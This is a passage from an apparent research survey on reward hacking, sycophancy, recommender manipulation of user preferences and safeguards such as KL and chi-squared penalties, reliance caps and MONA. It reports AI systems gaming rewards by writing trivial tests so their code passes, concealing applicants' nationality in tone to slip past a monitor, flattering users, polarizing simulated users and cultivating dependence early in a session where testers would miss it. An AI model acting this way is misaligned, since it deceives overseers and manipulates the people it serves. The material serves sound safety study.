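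How much stopping early helps also depends on how directly the feedback rewards flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied a different method, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. With randomly chosen pairs, sycophancy grew as the number of pairs increased, and it took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the level of the fully trained model. Stopping early would have avoided much of the sycophancy, but it would also have prevented most of the useful learning, because sycophancy grew at roughly the rate at which the model learned the preferences.

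### Best-of-n on the catalogue

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged and limits optimization pressure by limiting the number of drafts. In the catalogue, the drafts are n clips drawn at random. The feed shows a compulsive clip if at least one of the n is compulsive, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. It shows filler only if all n are filler, which has probability 0.39ⁿ. Otherwise it shows something useful.

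| n | Share of compulsive items | Average proxy score | True value per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.59 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.64 | 0.426 |
| 50 | 39% | 0.76 | −1.37 |

The first few draws help because they remove filler quickly. With three draws, the share of filler drops from 39% to 6%, while compulsive clips rise only from 1% to 3%. After that, little filler is left, and each extra draw mostly adds compulsive clips. From seven draws onwards, the user would be better off with random clips. Three draws also do better than the best KL penalty, so two limits with the same base distribution and proxy can produce quite different results.

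Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under fairly general conditions, true value has at most one turning point as n increases. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A designer who can measure true value on a sample of answers can therefore search for the best n without having to check for several peaks. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this by finding the point where slightly more optimization neither raises nor lowers true value.

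Khalaf and colleagues also test less greedy ways to select an answer. *Soft best-of-n* draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ · r), so the top-scoring answer is the most likely choice but not guaranteed. *Best-of-Poisson* draws a random number of answers, which lets a single setting closely approximate the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem. In one experiment, they made a proxy that was right about 95% of answers and ranked the top-scoring 5% in the wrong order. With about 50 draws or more, a well-tuned soft best-of-n scored around 10% higher on true reward than ordinary best-of-n. In another experiment, with trained reward models and noisy preference labels, tuning avoided the decline in true reward wherever one appeared. When the proxy was wrong throughout, the best setting ignored its scores.

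Softening doesn't always work better than using fewer draws. In the catalogue, the best soft version of 50 draws gives a true value of about 0.65, which is much better than −1.37 but still below the 0.774 from an ordinary best-of-3, because softening lets much of the filler back in. HedgeTune also needs true scores for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language-model judge or a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. This is a serious weakness when the problem is flattery or manipulation, since such judges often missed the subtler manipulation in the booking and risky-advice settings.

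### Rare, extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues showed that a KL penalty can also fail against rare, extreme exploits when the reward has a heavy tail. But they also proved that gradually weakening the penalty increases true value without limit if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit.

They acknowledge that training may not find the bad solutions in the heavy-tailed case, because other high-scoring models exist and the outcome depends on the details of training. But they worry about the common practice of holding KL divergence near a fixed target. If a model can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is, then at a fixed KL divergence it can keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme. It gains more by lowering the quality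 of its ordinary answers than by exploiting less often. They suggest a reward that is bounded or has a light tail, which rules out this failure.

Bounding the reward doesn't prevent flattery. A thumbs-up is already bounded, because it counts the same however delighted the user is. Proxy scores in the catalogue also stop at 1.0, and strong optimization still fills the feed with compulsive clips. Kwa and colleagues' result concerns rare exploits with enormous scores, unlike flattery, which is common and earns an ordinary score.

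Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a stricter penalty. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with true reward under the base distribution, and they replace KL divergence with the *chi-squared divergence*:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and original probabilities, while chi-squared depends on the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalizes large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily. In the catalogue, a feed of only compulsive clips is 9 times as far from random choice as a feed of only useful ones by KL, and about 150 times as far by chi-squared.

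If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · ( gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

where each gain is relative to the base distribution and in units of that reward's standard deviation there. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved. The formula also tells the designer how heavy to make the penalty.

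This works well in the catalogue, where the correlation is only 0.26. The recommended penalty produces a feed with about 96% useful clips, 4% compulsive ones and no filler. The feed's true value is about 0.77, compared with 0.646 for the best KL penalty, and the theorem guarantees at least 0.70. The designer needs to know the correlation, which means measuring true value on a sample of ordinary clips. In the version where 30% of clips are compulsive, the correlation is negative, so the theorem doesn't apply.

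Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the penalty on a language model, using a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy.

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 9.16 |
| Starting model | 16.37 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 |

Using a penalty mattered far more than which penalty was used. The true reward collapsed without one. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between repeated runs with the KL penalty. The table also reports the best strength found for each penalty, judged by the true reward, which a developer wouldn't normally have.

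The chi-squared penalty made a bigger difference in a simulation of insulin dosing, but only when it applied to the situations the system reached as well as the actions it took. A system that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to ordinary dosing but left patients with glucose far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent when each reply counts as a separate task, as in standard chatbot training, but they differ when training covers whole conversations.

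### Errors close to ordinary behaviour

All these limits assume that the proxy's worst errors are some distance from the model's ordinary behavior. Wahi gives an exact calculation for a case where this assumption fails, in a system with only five possible outputs. The system's average true reward starts at 0.3085. One tightly limited way of optimizing it can shift probability only along a single direction and only up to a fixed amount. This roughly models editing a prompt under a size limit.

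Wahi tried this method with two faulty proxies. Proxy A gives its highest scores to two poor outputs that the starting system rarely produces. Proxy B badly overrates a worthless output that the starting system produces half the time.

| Proxy | True reward at the bound | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|
| A: overrates rare outputs | 0.603 | 1.2 nats |
| B: overrates a common output | 0.042 | 0.44 nats |

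With proxy A, the bounded method could not concentrate on the worst output, and it nearly doubled the starting reward. Best-of-n first reached a true reward of 0.680, then fell towards 0.100 as n grew. With proxy B, the bounded method nearly eliminated true reward. Measured by KL divergence, calculated from Wahi's numbers, this failure was much closer to the starting point than the success with proxy A, so a cap of half a nat would have allowed the failure while blocking the success.

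Real sycophancy may resemble proxy B. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at several stages of training in three open model families (SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3). All the base models, which had no chatbot training, scored high on *regressive sycophancy*, where a model gives way to a user who is wrong. Preference training reduced this in two families and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in the third. On another measure, two families showed most of their increase before preference training began. If flattery is already common in the starting model, a rule that keeps the trained model close to the starting model will preserve the flattery.

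According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), studies disagree about the size of the effect partly because of how they measure it. Many count how often a model changes its answer after a user objects. That number depends on both how strongly the objection moves the model and how firmly the model held its original answer, and later training mostly changes the latter.

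### Flattery as the pressure rises

The tests by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Khalaf and colleagues provide little evidence about manipulation, because both treat a reward model's score as the true reward. That score may count flattery as a success, as may the score from Gao and colleagues' gold model. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects on real people, but they compared selection with no selection and did not test how the effects change with the number of drafts.

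*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) measured how sycophancy changed as answers were optimized more strongly against the preference model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The optimization was done both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n. Some forms of sycophancy increased with more optimization and others decreased, probably in part because the preference model also rewarded other qualities. In a separate analysis of 15,000 human comparisons, the paper found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, but also preferred truthful ones.

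They then kept the selection method but changed the proxy by adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the preference model scored. This made the preference model favour sycophancy less. Best-of-n with this version gave more truthful answers than with the original, so the effect of the same amount of selection depended on the proxy.

More recently, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found a similar result when it measured sycophancy, or inappropriate agreement with users, over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. In 20 training runs, the rewards emphasized a particular value, such as mentorship, and in another 20 they suppressed one. The two groups diverged during training, and by the end, 19 of the 20 runs that emphasized a value were more sycophantic on average than a neutral run, while all 20 that suppressed one were less so. Most of the individual differences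 from the neutral run were within the margin of error, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the result for any one value. Both groups trained for the same number of steps, so the rewards determined whether training made the model more or less sycophantic.

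## Do recommenders that optimize engagement manipulate their users?

A recommender also learns from people's reactions, but it may serve the same person for years, so it could change what that person likes as well as exploit it. The charge that engagement-optimizing recommenders manipulate people, by influence that gets around their own judgement, combines three claims:

- Engagement is a poor proxy for what users value.
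- Recommenders change users' preferences.
- They do so because the optimization rewards it.

Good field evidence shows that, at least with political content, engagement can be a poor proxy for what users want. Evidence that recommenders cause lasting changes in users' preferences is weak, and evidence that optimization drives such changes comes mostly from simulations.

### Long sessions that are worth nothing

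*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that only wants to make its users happy but can only observe how long they stay. The model is based on the example of a host who sees guests empty a bowl of potato chips and may conclude that they want more, when some of them wish the host would take the bowl away.

Each user in the model has two decision-makers. "System 2" is thoughtful and looks ahead, and its judgement counts as what the user really wants. "System 1" is impulsive. When an item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next item without deciding to. Four numbers then determine how a session goes:

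- v is the average value of an item to system 2, while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the content's *moreishness*, the chance that an item hooks system 1.

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user would then like to leave, but can't until an item fails to hook system 1, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

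session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If a visit would have negative value, the user doesn't open the app. The results below take v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish (p = 0, q = 0.5) | 2 | 4 |
| Moreish (p = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 3 | 3 |
| Very moreish (p = 0.8, q = 0.5) | 6 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer (p = 0, q = 0.83) | 6 | 12 |

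The last two feeds both hold the user for six items, but one is worth nothing to the user and the other is worth 12, so the platform can't tell from session length which it has built. If it makes the very moreish feed any more moreish, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the highest engagement always gives the user exactly zero value.

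Engagement can also be a misleading measure without any moreishness, if content holds people's interest for longer but gives them less value per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. But in the model, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the best result available if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

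Users in this model can't do worse than zero on average, because system 2 correctly predicts what a visit will be worth. Real people who open an app for five minutes and stay for an hour, day after day, could do worse. The model also keeps tastes fixed, so a feed can exploit users but can't change what they like.

### An audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the site's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order.

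Using the accounts people follow as the baseline helps separate the effect of the ranking from that of people's own choices. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. The differences below are in standard deviations of the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
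| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their political out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. People also liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall, so engagement was of some use as a proxy for what they wanted. But they wanted the political tweets it chose less than the ones they would have seen without it. The ranking's effects on how much people wanted the tweets were small, and its effect on anger was considerably larger.

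Milli and colleagues built a third feed by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but mainly because it removed tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preference is therefore a proxy too, and a person who thinks it important to hear from opponents might not endorse the feed their answers produced. A version that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side.

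The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. The algorithm also influences the baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. The study is still solid evidence that engagement differed from stated preference on one large platform. It measures a single moment, so it can't show whether the ranking permanently changed anyone's preferences.

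### Lasting changes in preferences

Recommendations can affect people in the short term. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Carroll and colleagues' survey of AI manipulation also cites studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences.

Lasting effects are harder to find. Milli and colleagues point to experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on people's hostility towards political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. These experiments couldn't detect slower, indirect effects, such as users learning to write angrier posts because the ranking rewards anger.

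Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for a gradual change in twenty years of Amazon book ratings. The measure, *Barrier-to-Exit*, is meant to capture how much effort people must make to show that their preferences have changed. Each person has a score for each category, such as thrillers, which is the sum of their star ratings over a period, with more weight given to books that fit the category well. The person's usual range is two standard deviations either side of their recent average, and a preference counts as changed when the score goes from above this range to below it. Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of the scores in between, so it is higher when a person gives more ratings, or more favourable ones, during the change.

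Between 1998 and 2018, Barrier-to-Exit grew by about 1.8% a year, or about 43% in total, after adjusting for how many books people rated. This fits the theory that companies make preferences harder to change because predictable customers are more profitable.

The sample makes this hard to interpret. The data set had about 15 million users, but the measure could be calculated only for the 50,626 (about one in 300) who rated many books and whose preferences changed by its definition. Anyone whom the recommender had completely locked into thrillers would never drop below the usual range, so the study would leave out the people most relevant to its question.

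Ratings are also only a small part of what Amazon's recommender uses, since it probably learns more from browsing and purchases. And the study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the recommender's effect from everything else that changed about Amazon and its customers over those twenty years. Rystrøm describes an earlier study of the film site MovieLens that shows why a comparison group matters. Users there saw a narrower range of films over time, but the range narrowed less for people who followed the recommendations. Rystrøm concludes that the Amazon result is no "smoking gun" for manipulation, and it is only weak evidence that the recommender changed what people like at all.

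### Why a recommender might change its users

Some people are easier to satisfy than others. Their tastes may be stronger or more predictable, or the platform may have more of what they like. If recommendations can change people's tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy, a system whose objective includes future engagement has an incentive to change them.

For example, suppose a left-leaning user clicks on 40% of the left-wing articles they see and 10% of the right-wing ones, and that each right-wing article annoys them enough to raise their click rate on left-wing articles by two percentage points. Showing one right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average. If twenty left-wing articles follow, it also gains 0.4 clicks, so the system gets more clicks overall by making the user more partisan. A system that counted only the next click would show the left-wing article.

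*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) calls this *user tampering*, and distinguishes whether an algorithm could learn to do it from whether it has. Tampering is *learnable* if influencing a user's hidden interests is a way to get more reward, which the paper argues is true of almost all leading recommenders trained by reinforcement learning. An algorithm *exploits* tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences.

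They tested this in a simulation where a recommender shows a user thirty articles from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. They programmed the users so that articles from the opposing side made them more partisan, a simplified version of an effect that some studies have found on social media. A standard Q-learning algorithm developed a strategy with three stages for left-leaning users:

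1. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed the user's leaning.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often.

It did the reverse with right-leaning users. It mostly showed centrist articles to the centrist, whom it couldn't polarize. It also used the strategy on users who were not in its training.

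Tampering gained the system surprisingly little. A crude strategy of recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Yet every time the researchers repeated the training, the system learned to tamper. A platform with users like these could forbid tampering and lose little engagement, but it couldn't count on the algorithm to settle on the harmless strategy on its own.

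This is a simulation with the polarizing effect built in. It also uses a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best strategy, whereas the large-scale versions that platforms use might never find it. The result shows that an ordinary algorithm can exploit such an effect where one exists, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in real people.

The evidence of manipulation on real platforms is only suggestive. Carroll and colleagues note in their survey that the spread of clickbait and angry posts is what we would expect if recommenders had learned to promote whatever provokes a reaction, and that companies have had to demote such posts deliberately. But the same pattern could arise because people like sharing these posts and publishers like writing them. Promoting such posts also exploits reactions that people already have, which doesn't require changing their preferences.

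### A limit on influence

To prevent tampering, a designer could make the system optimize less or limit how much it changes the user. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach. It penalizes shifts in the user's preferences, whereas a KL penalty applies to shifts in the system's behaviour away from ordinary behaviour. The recommender can optimize for engagement as strongly as possible, as long as the user doesn't change too much.

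The method has four steps:

1. Learn how preferences change. A neural network studies logs of what people saw and chose, and estimates what each person will like next. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training checks the estimates against people's actual choices, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices.
2. Simulate the new recommender before releasing it. The network predicts what a person would choose from the first list of recommendations, adds that choice to the person's history, and repeats the process.
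3. Define *safe shifts*, which are changes in preferences that the designers are willing to trust. One reference point is the person's initial preferences. The other is their "natural" preferences, meaning those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.
4. Train the recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well its items suit the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

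A recommender that turned a cooking enthusiast into a fan of political rants could do well on the first score but would do badly on the other two. The safe shifts define a *trust region*, within which the designers accept changes without having to work out which are good. The designers don't claim that every change outside it is bad, so the penalty will sometimes discourage harmless or even welcome ones.

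The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because only then could they know the true preferences.

| Recommender | Suits current preferences | Suits initial preferences | Suits natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by driving users' preferences towards a single region, where their choices were more predictable. Judged by their original preferences, the feed then had slightly negative value. The penalty largely prevented this, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which is more than the "slight" reduction the paper describes.

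These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. Training on the learned model worked nearly as well, but the model was less reliable for estimating how dangerous a recommender was. It gave the unpenalized long-horizon system a score of 2.05 for natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalized system as safer, so a designer could use such a model to compare two recommenders but should hesitate to use it to certify that one is safe.

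Like the tampering study, this is a simulation. Carroll and colleagues designed it so that users' preferences could shift and the recommender would benefit from shifting them. They state that real settings won't necessarily have this property.

The choice of a natural baseline is also contentious. In a later survey, Carroll and colleagues ask whether having no recommender should mean random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. People might also become more polarized without the recommender, and it is unclear why a designer should preserve that polarization. A random feed has the same weakness as a quantilizer's base distribution. If 30% of a catalogue is compulsive, the "natural" preferences are those people develop when about 30% of what they see is compulsive.

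Safe shifts also don't address moreishness. The method infers preferences from choices, so a clip that exploits a weakness the user has always had will seem to suit their initial preferences.

### Users who click less

People can also limit a recommender's influence themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they find their opinions drifting. An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. After a click, a user's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of the people around them, and the recommended item. If they don't click, the average excludes the item. A *passive* user always clicks with the same probability, while a *reactive* user cuts that probability by a fixed factor whenever their opinion is too far from their original one.

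In one experiment, the weights are 0.4 for the original opinion, 0.1 for other people and 0.5 for the item. Everyone starts with an opinion of −1, and the feed always recommends items at +1. People who click on everything end up at about 0.11. According to the paper's formula, a single reactive user among them ends up at about −0.78, so their opinion moves only a fifth as far. The remaining drift comes from the influence of the people around them, who are still clicking.

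This protection can make users miss content they value. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if the recommendations pull the user's opinion strongly enough, the reactive user's clicking probability almost surely falls to zero, so the user ignores the feed. They also work out when this is worthwhile, which depends on how much the user values the content compared with keeping their original opinion. In the model, every move away from that opinion is a loss, even one caused by a good argument.

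These results come from proofs and simulations. Real users would also have to notice that they were drifting, which is difficult if the influence is covert. And the platform may not detect their resistance, because one reactive user in a hundred barely changes the overall click rate.

### Telling manipulation from learning

Suppose someone joins a video app and six months later watches almost nothing but football. The recommender may have discovered an interest in football or created one. In both cases the feed narrows and engagement rises, so click logs can't show which happened. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of two students who click on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics and the other has friends in the cover photos, so they will react differently to the next article even though their logs are identical.

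An experiment could test whether a recommender only learns people's tastes or also changes them. A platform could randomly give some people the engagement feed and others a chronological one for several months, then give everyone the same varied feed and compare what the two groups choose. Their choices should be similar if the recommender had only learned their tastes, but should still differ if it had changed them. Researchers could then check how long any difference lasted.

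Such a difference wouldn't show that the optimization was responsible, since any feed influences people somewhat. The definition of exploited tampering suggests a test. The platform could train a second recommender in a simulation where recommendations have no effect on later preferences, and look for recommendations that only the original system makes. It could also check the logs for items that the original system predicted a person would skip, but that raised their engagement later. Recommenders also show unlikely items to find out what people enjoy, but this should become less common once the system has learned a person's preferences. In the tampering simulation, the system recommended most of the polarizing articles after it had identified the user's leaning.

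Surveys could help show whether people were glad of a change or merely more engaged. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest comparing satisfaction with session length, because in their model it is a sign of moreish content if satisfaction falls as sessions get longer. Platforms could also ask people how much time they had wanted to spend, or whether they approve of how their tastes have changed.

Almost all of these tests need a platform's cooperation, and a company has little reason to publish evidence that it manipulates its users. Twitter released parts of its ranking code but not the trained model's weights, which the survey by Carroll and colleagues calls the most important component for auditing manipulation. Outside researchers can create fake accounts and record what a recommender shows them, but a fake account has no preferences for the recommender to change.

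## Can limited influence in each exchange still add up over time?

Limiting each recommendation or reply restricts what a system can do in one exchange, but people may use the same feed or chatbot for years. Small effects can add up if they keep pushing in the same direction. Similarly, quantilizing each clip separately can still make a particular sequence of twenty about a million times more likely. A person may also come to follow the system's suggestions more often, so the same modest suggestion would have more effect in the second year than in the first.

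### A model of growing reliance

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an AI that can only give advice, which seems safe because people are free to ignore it. In Oberman's example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the person follows the directions turn by turn and couldn't work out the route alone, although they still want to go to the same places.

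In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. In each round, the person does what the advisor suggests with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Each message then changes ε:

new ε = (1 − δ) · ε + η · (1 − ε)

Here δ is how quickly reliance fades with disuse, and η is how much the message increases it. η is zero for a plain, helpful answer and higher for a flattering message that encourages dependence. The factor (1 − ε) makes reliance grow more slowly as less independence remains. If every message has an η of 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, it reaches 1% after one message and 63% after a hundred.

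Oberman measures a person's power by the value they can still guarantee, whatever the advisor says:

W = max over the person's plans of ( min over the advisor's messages of expected value )

Suppose a person earns one point per round by doing a hard but worthwhile task, and the advisor can steer them to an easy, worthless one. At ε = 0.3, the person can guarantee themselves only 0.7 points per round. If the advisor always recommends the worthwhile task, the person earns the full point but can still guarantee only 0.7, because they couldn't resist if the advice changed. The measure therefore shows a loss of control before any harm occurs. It also counts justified reliance on a trustworthy advisor as a loss.

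### When cultivating reliance pays

The advisor in the model tries to maximize the user's approval. Its reward in each round is the approval its message earns, plus α · ε, because a user who already relies on the advisor questions it less and rates the same answer higher. A cultivating message is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it earns c less approval in that round, but it also raises ε, which increases approval in later rounds.

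Whether this pays depends on the advisor's patience, γ, which is the weight it gives to each round relative to the one before. Starting from no reliance, one cultivating message adds αη to the next round's approval and a shrinking amount to every round after that. With discounting, the total is γαη / (1 − γ(1 − δ)), which exceeds the cost when

γ > c / ( αη + c(1 − δ) )

In Oberman's example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade, so the threshold for γ is about 0.909. An advisor with γ = 0.95 is patient enough to cultivate reliance if the relationship lasts. But if a reset returns reliance to zero after every session, the extra approval has to arrive before the session ends. A cultivating message in the first round of a 15-round session adds about 0.097 in later approval, which is less than the 0.1 it gives up. In a 16-round session it adds about 0.102. The optimal advisor therefore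 cultivates reliance in 16-round sessions but never in 15-round ones.

The switch is sharp, but its immediate effect is tiny. The following figures come from applying Oberman's formulas to sessions of different lengths.

| Rounds before a reset | Cultivating messages | Reliance they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 16 | 1 | 1% |
| 30 | 12 | 11% |
| 100 | 54 | 42% |
| No reset | 64 | 47% |

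The advisor sends all its cultivating messages at the start, then gives plain answers. A tester who looked at only the later rounds would see a helpful advisor and a user who follows its advice nearly half the time.

### Caps, resets and one-off checks

Oberman compares three safeguards. The first is a check at deployment that no message can shift the person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance, ε. Every message passes, because a person who follows advice 1% of the time can't be moved by more than 1%. Messages still pass when reliance has reached 47%. The check doesn't limit how far ε can grow, so it guarantees nothing about the eventual loss.

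The second safeguard is a cap that holds ε below some level ε̄ however the relationship develops. The most value the person can lose from their guarantee is then

ε̄ / (1 − γ)²

if each round is worth at most one point. At γ = 0.95, the whole future is worth up to 20 points, and a cap of 1% limits the loss to 4. A cap of 5% gives a bound of 20 points, which is no protection at all. The bound covers the worst case, and in the example of the hard and easy tasks a 5% cap limits the loss to 5%. The model takes the cap as given, though, and a real designer would have to find a way to measure and limit how often someone follows advice.

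A regular reset removes the advisor's incentive to cultivate reliance if the sessions are short enough. But it doesn't limit how much influence the advisor could gain within a session, which may be large if the user already trusts it at the start or builds rapport quickly. The cap does limit influence, but may leave the incentive in place.

Neither safeguard undoes harm that the advisor has already caused. Oberman illustrates this with a world that has a good state and a bad state that nobody can leave. If the advisor always pushes towards the bad state and the cap is 1%, a person in the good state has a 99% chance of staying there each round, but only a 37% chance of still being there after a hundred rounds. Similarly, if a chatbot persuades someone to drop out of university, they don't get their place back when the chat history disappears.

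These proofs use a deliberately simple model. Reliance is a single number, although a person may trust a chatbot about recipes and ignore it about money. People in the model either follow the advice or ignore it, so they can't use it to improve their own plans, for example by guessing from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead. Oberman also assumes that reliance raises approval, but doesn't estimate by how much.

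The model also leaves out changes in what people want. An advisor could gradually change someone's goals without affecting ε, and neither a cap nor a reset would address that. Carroll's penalty on preference shifts targets this kind of change. Another omission is the loss of skills through disuse, which a reset can't reverse. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults described losing confidence and seeing their abilities weaken as they came to depend on chatbots. These are their own impressions, but they suggest this omission matters.

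### Training a system to look one step ahead

Oberman's threshold suggests making the advisor less patient. Developers can do this in training by rewarding each action only for its immediate result, so the system has no reason to set up a later reward. The obvious drawback is that useful work often requires planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address this with *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. An overseer judges how useful each step is likely to be for the rest of the task and adds that judgement to the step's reward. The system then chooses the action that maximizes

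immediate reward + the overseer's approval

while ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of this and all later rewards. The system can still learn long plans under MONA, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step.

Farquhar and colleagues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to compare the two methods on tasks where gaming the reward took two steps. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the problem properly, and then for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote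 better code.

In the other task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and raised doubts about identical finances when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely penalized this, and the model scored higher than it could have without the hidden information. When the researchers changed the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities didn't affect its performance.

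Both models in each task received the same rewards from the same imperfect overseer, so the shorter horizon made the difference. This is good evidence that the method can prevent a trick that nobody detects. However, Farquhar and colleagues chose tasks where they expected such tricks, and the tasks had only two steps, which is very short for a relationship with a user. They studied longer sequences only in a small simulated grid, where an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice and was more likely to do so with a longer horizon. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent needed to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but some horizons still allowed good performance without tampering.

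The overseer also has to base approval on a prediction, not the observed outcome. In a version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from the rewritten application. The trick returned because the new model learned to influence the copy through tone.

MONA's main drawback is that it loses good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would have made such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring would be enough.

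MONA also can't prevent tricks that work in a single step. A flattering reply wins approval immediately, so a one-step system still has an incentive to give it. The system may also have an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful a step will be. MONA would remove the incentive for Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender to polarize users to get later clicks, but not the incentive to play a clip that hooks someone immediately.

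### When short-sighted training still rewards the long term

A developer can train a system with a one-step horizon and still get one that acts for the long term. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a recommender that predicts what people will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better, but also by making its users' interests more predictable or by driving away people with unusual tastes. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* if it exists but training doesn't lead the system to act on it. A short horizon hides the incentive to change the audience because the benefit comes later.

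They tested this with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on its present reward should never learn to cooperate, and simple learners mostly didn't. They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Each learner was still training on its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer loop copied them.

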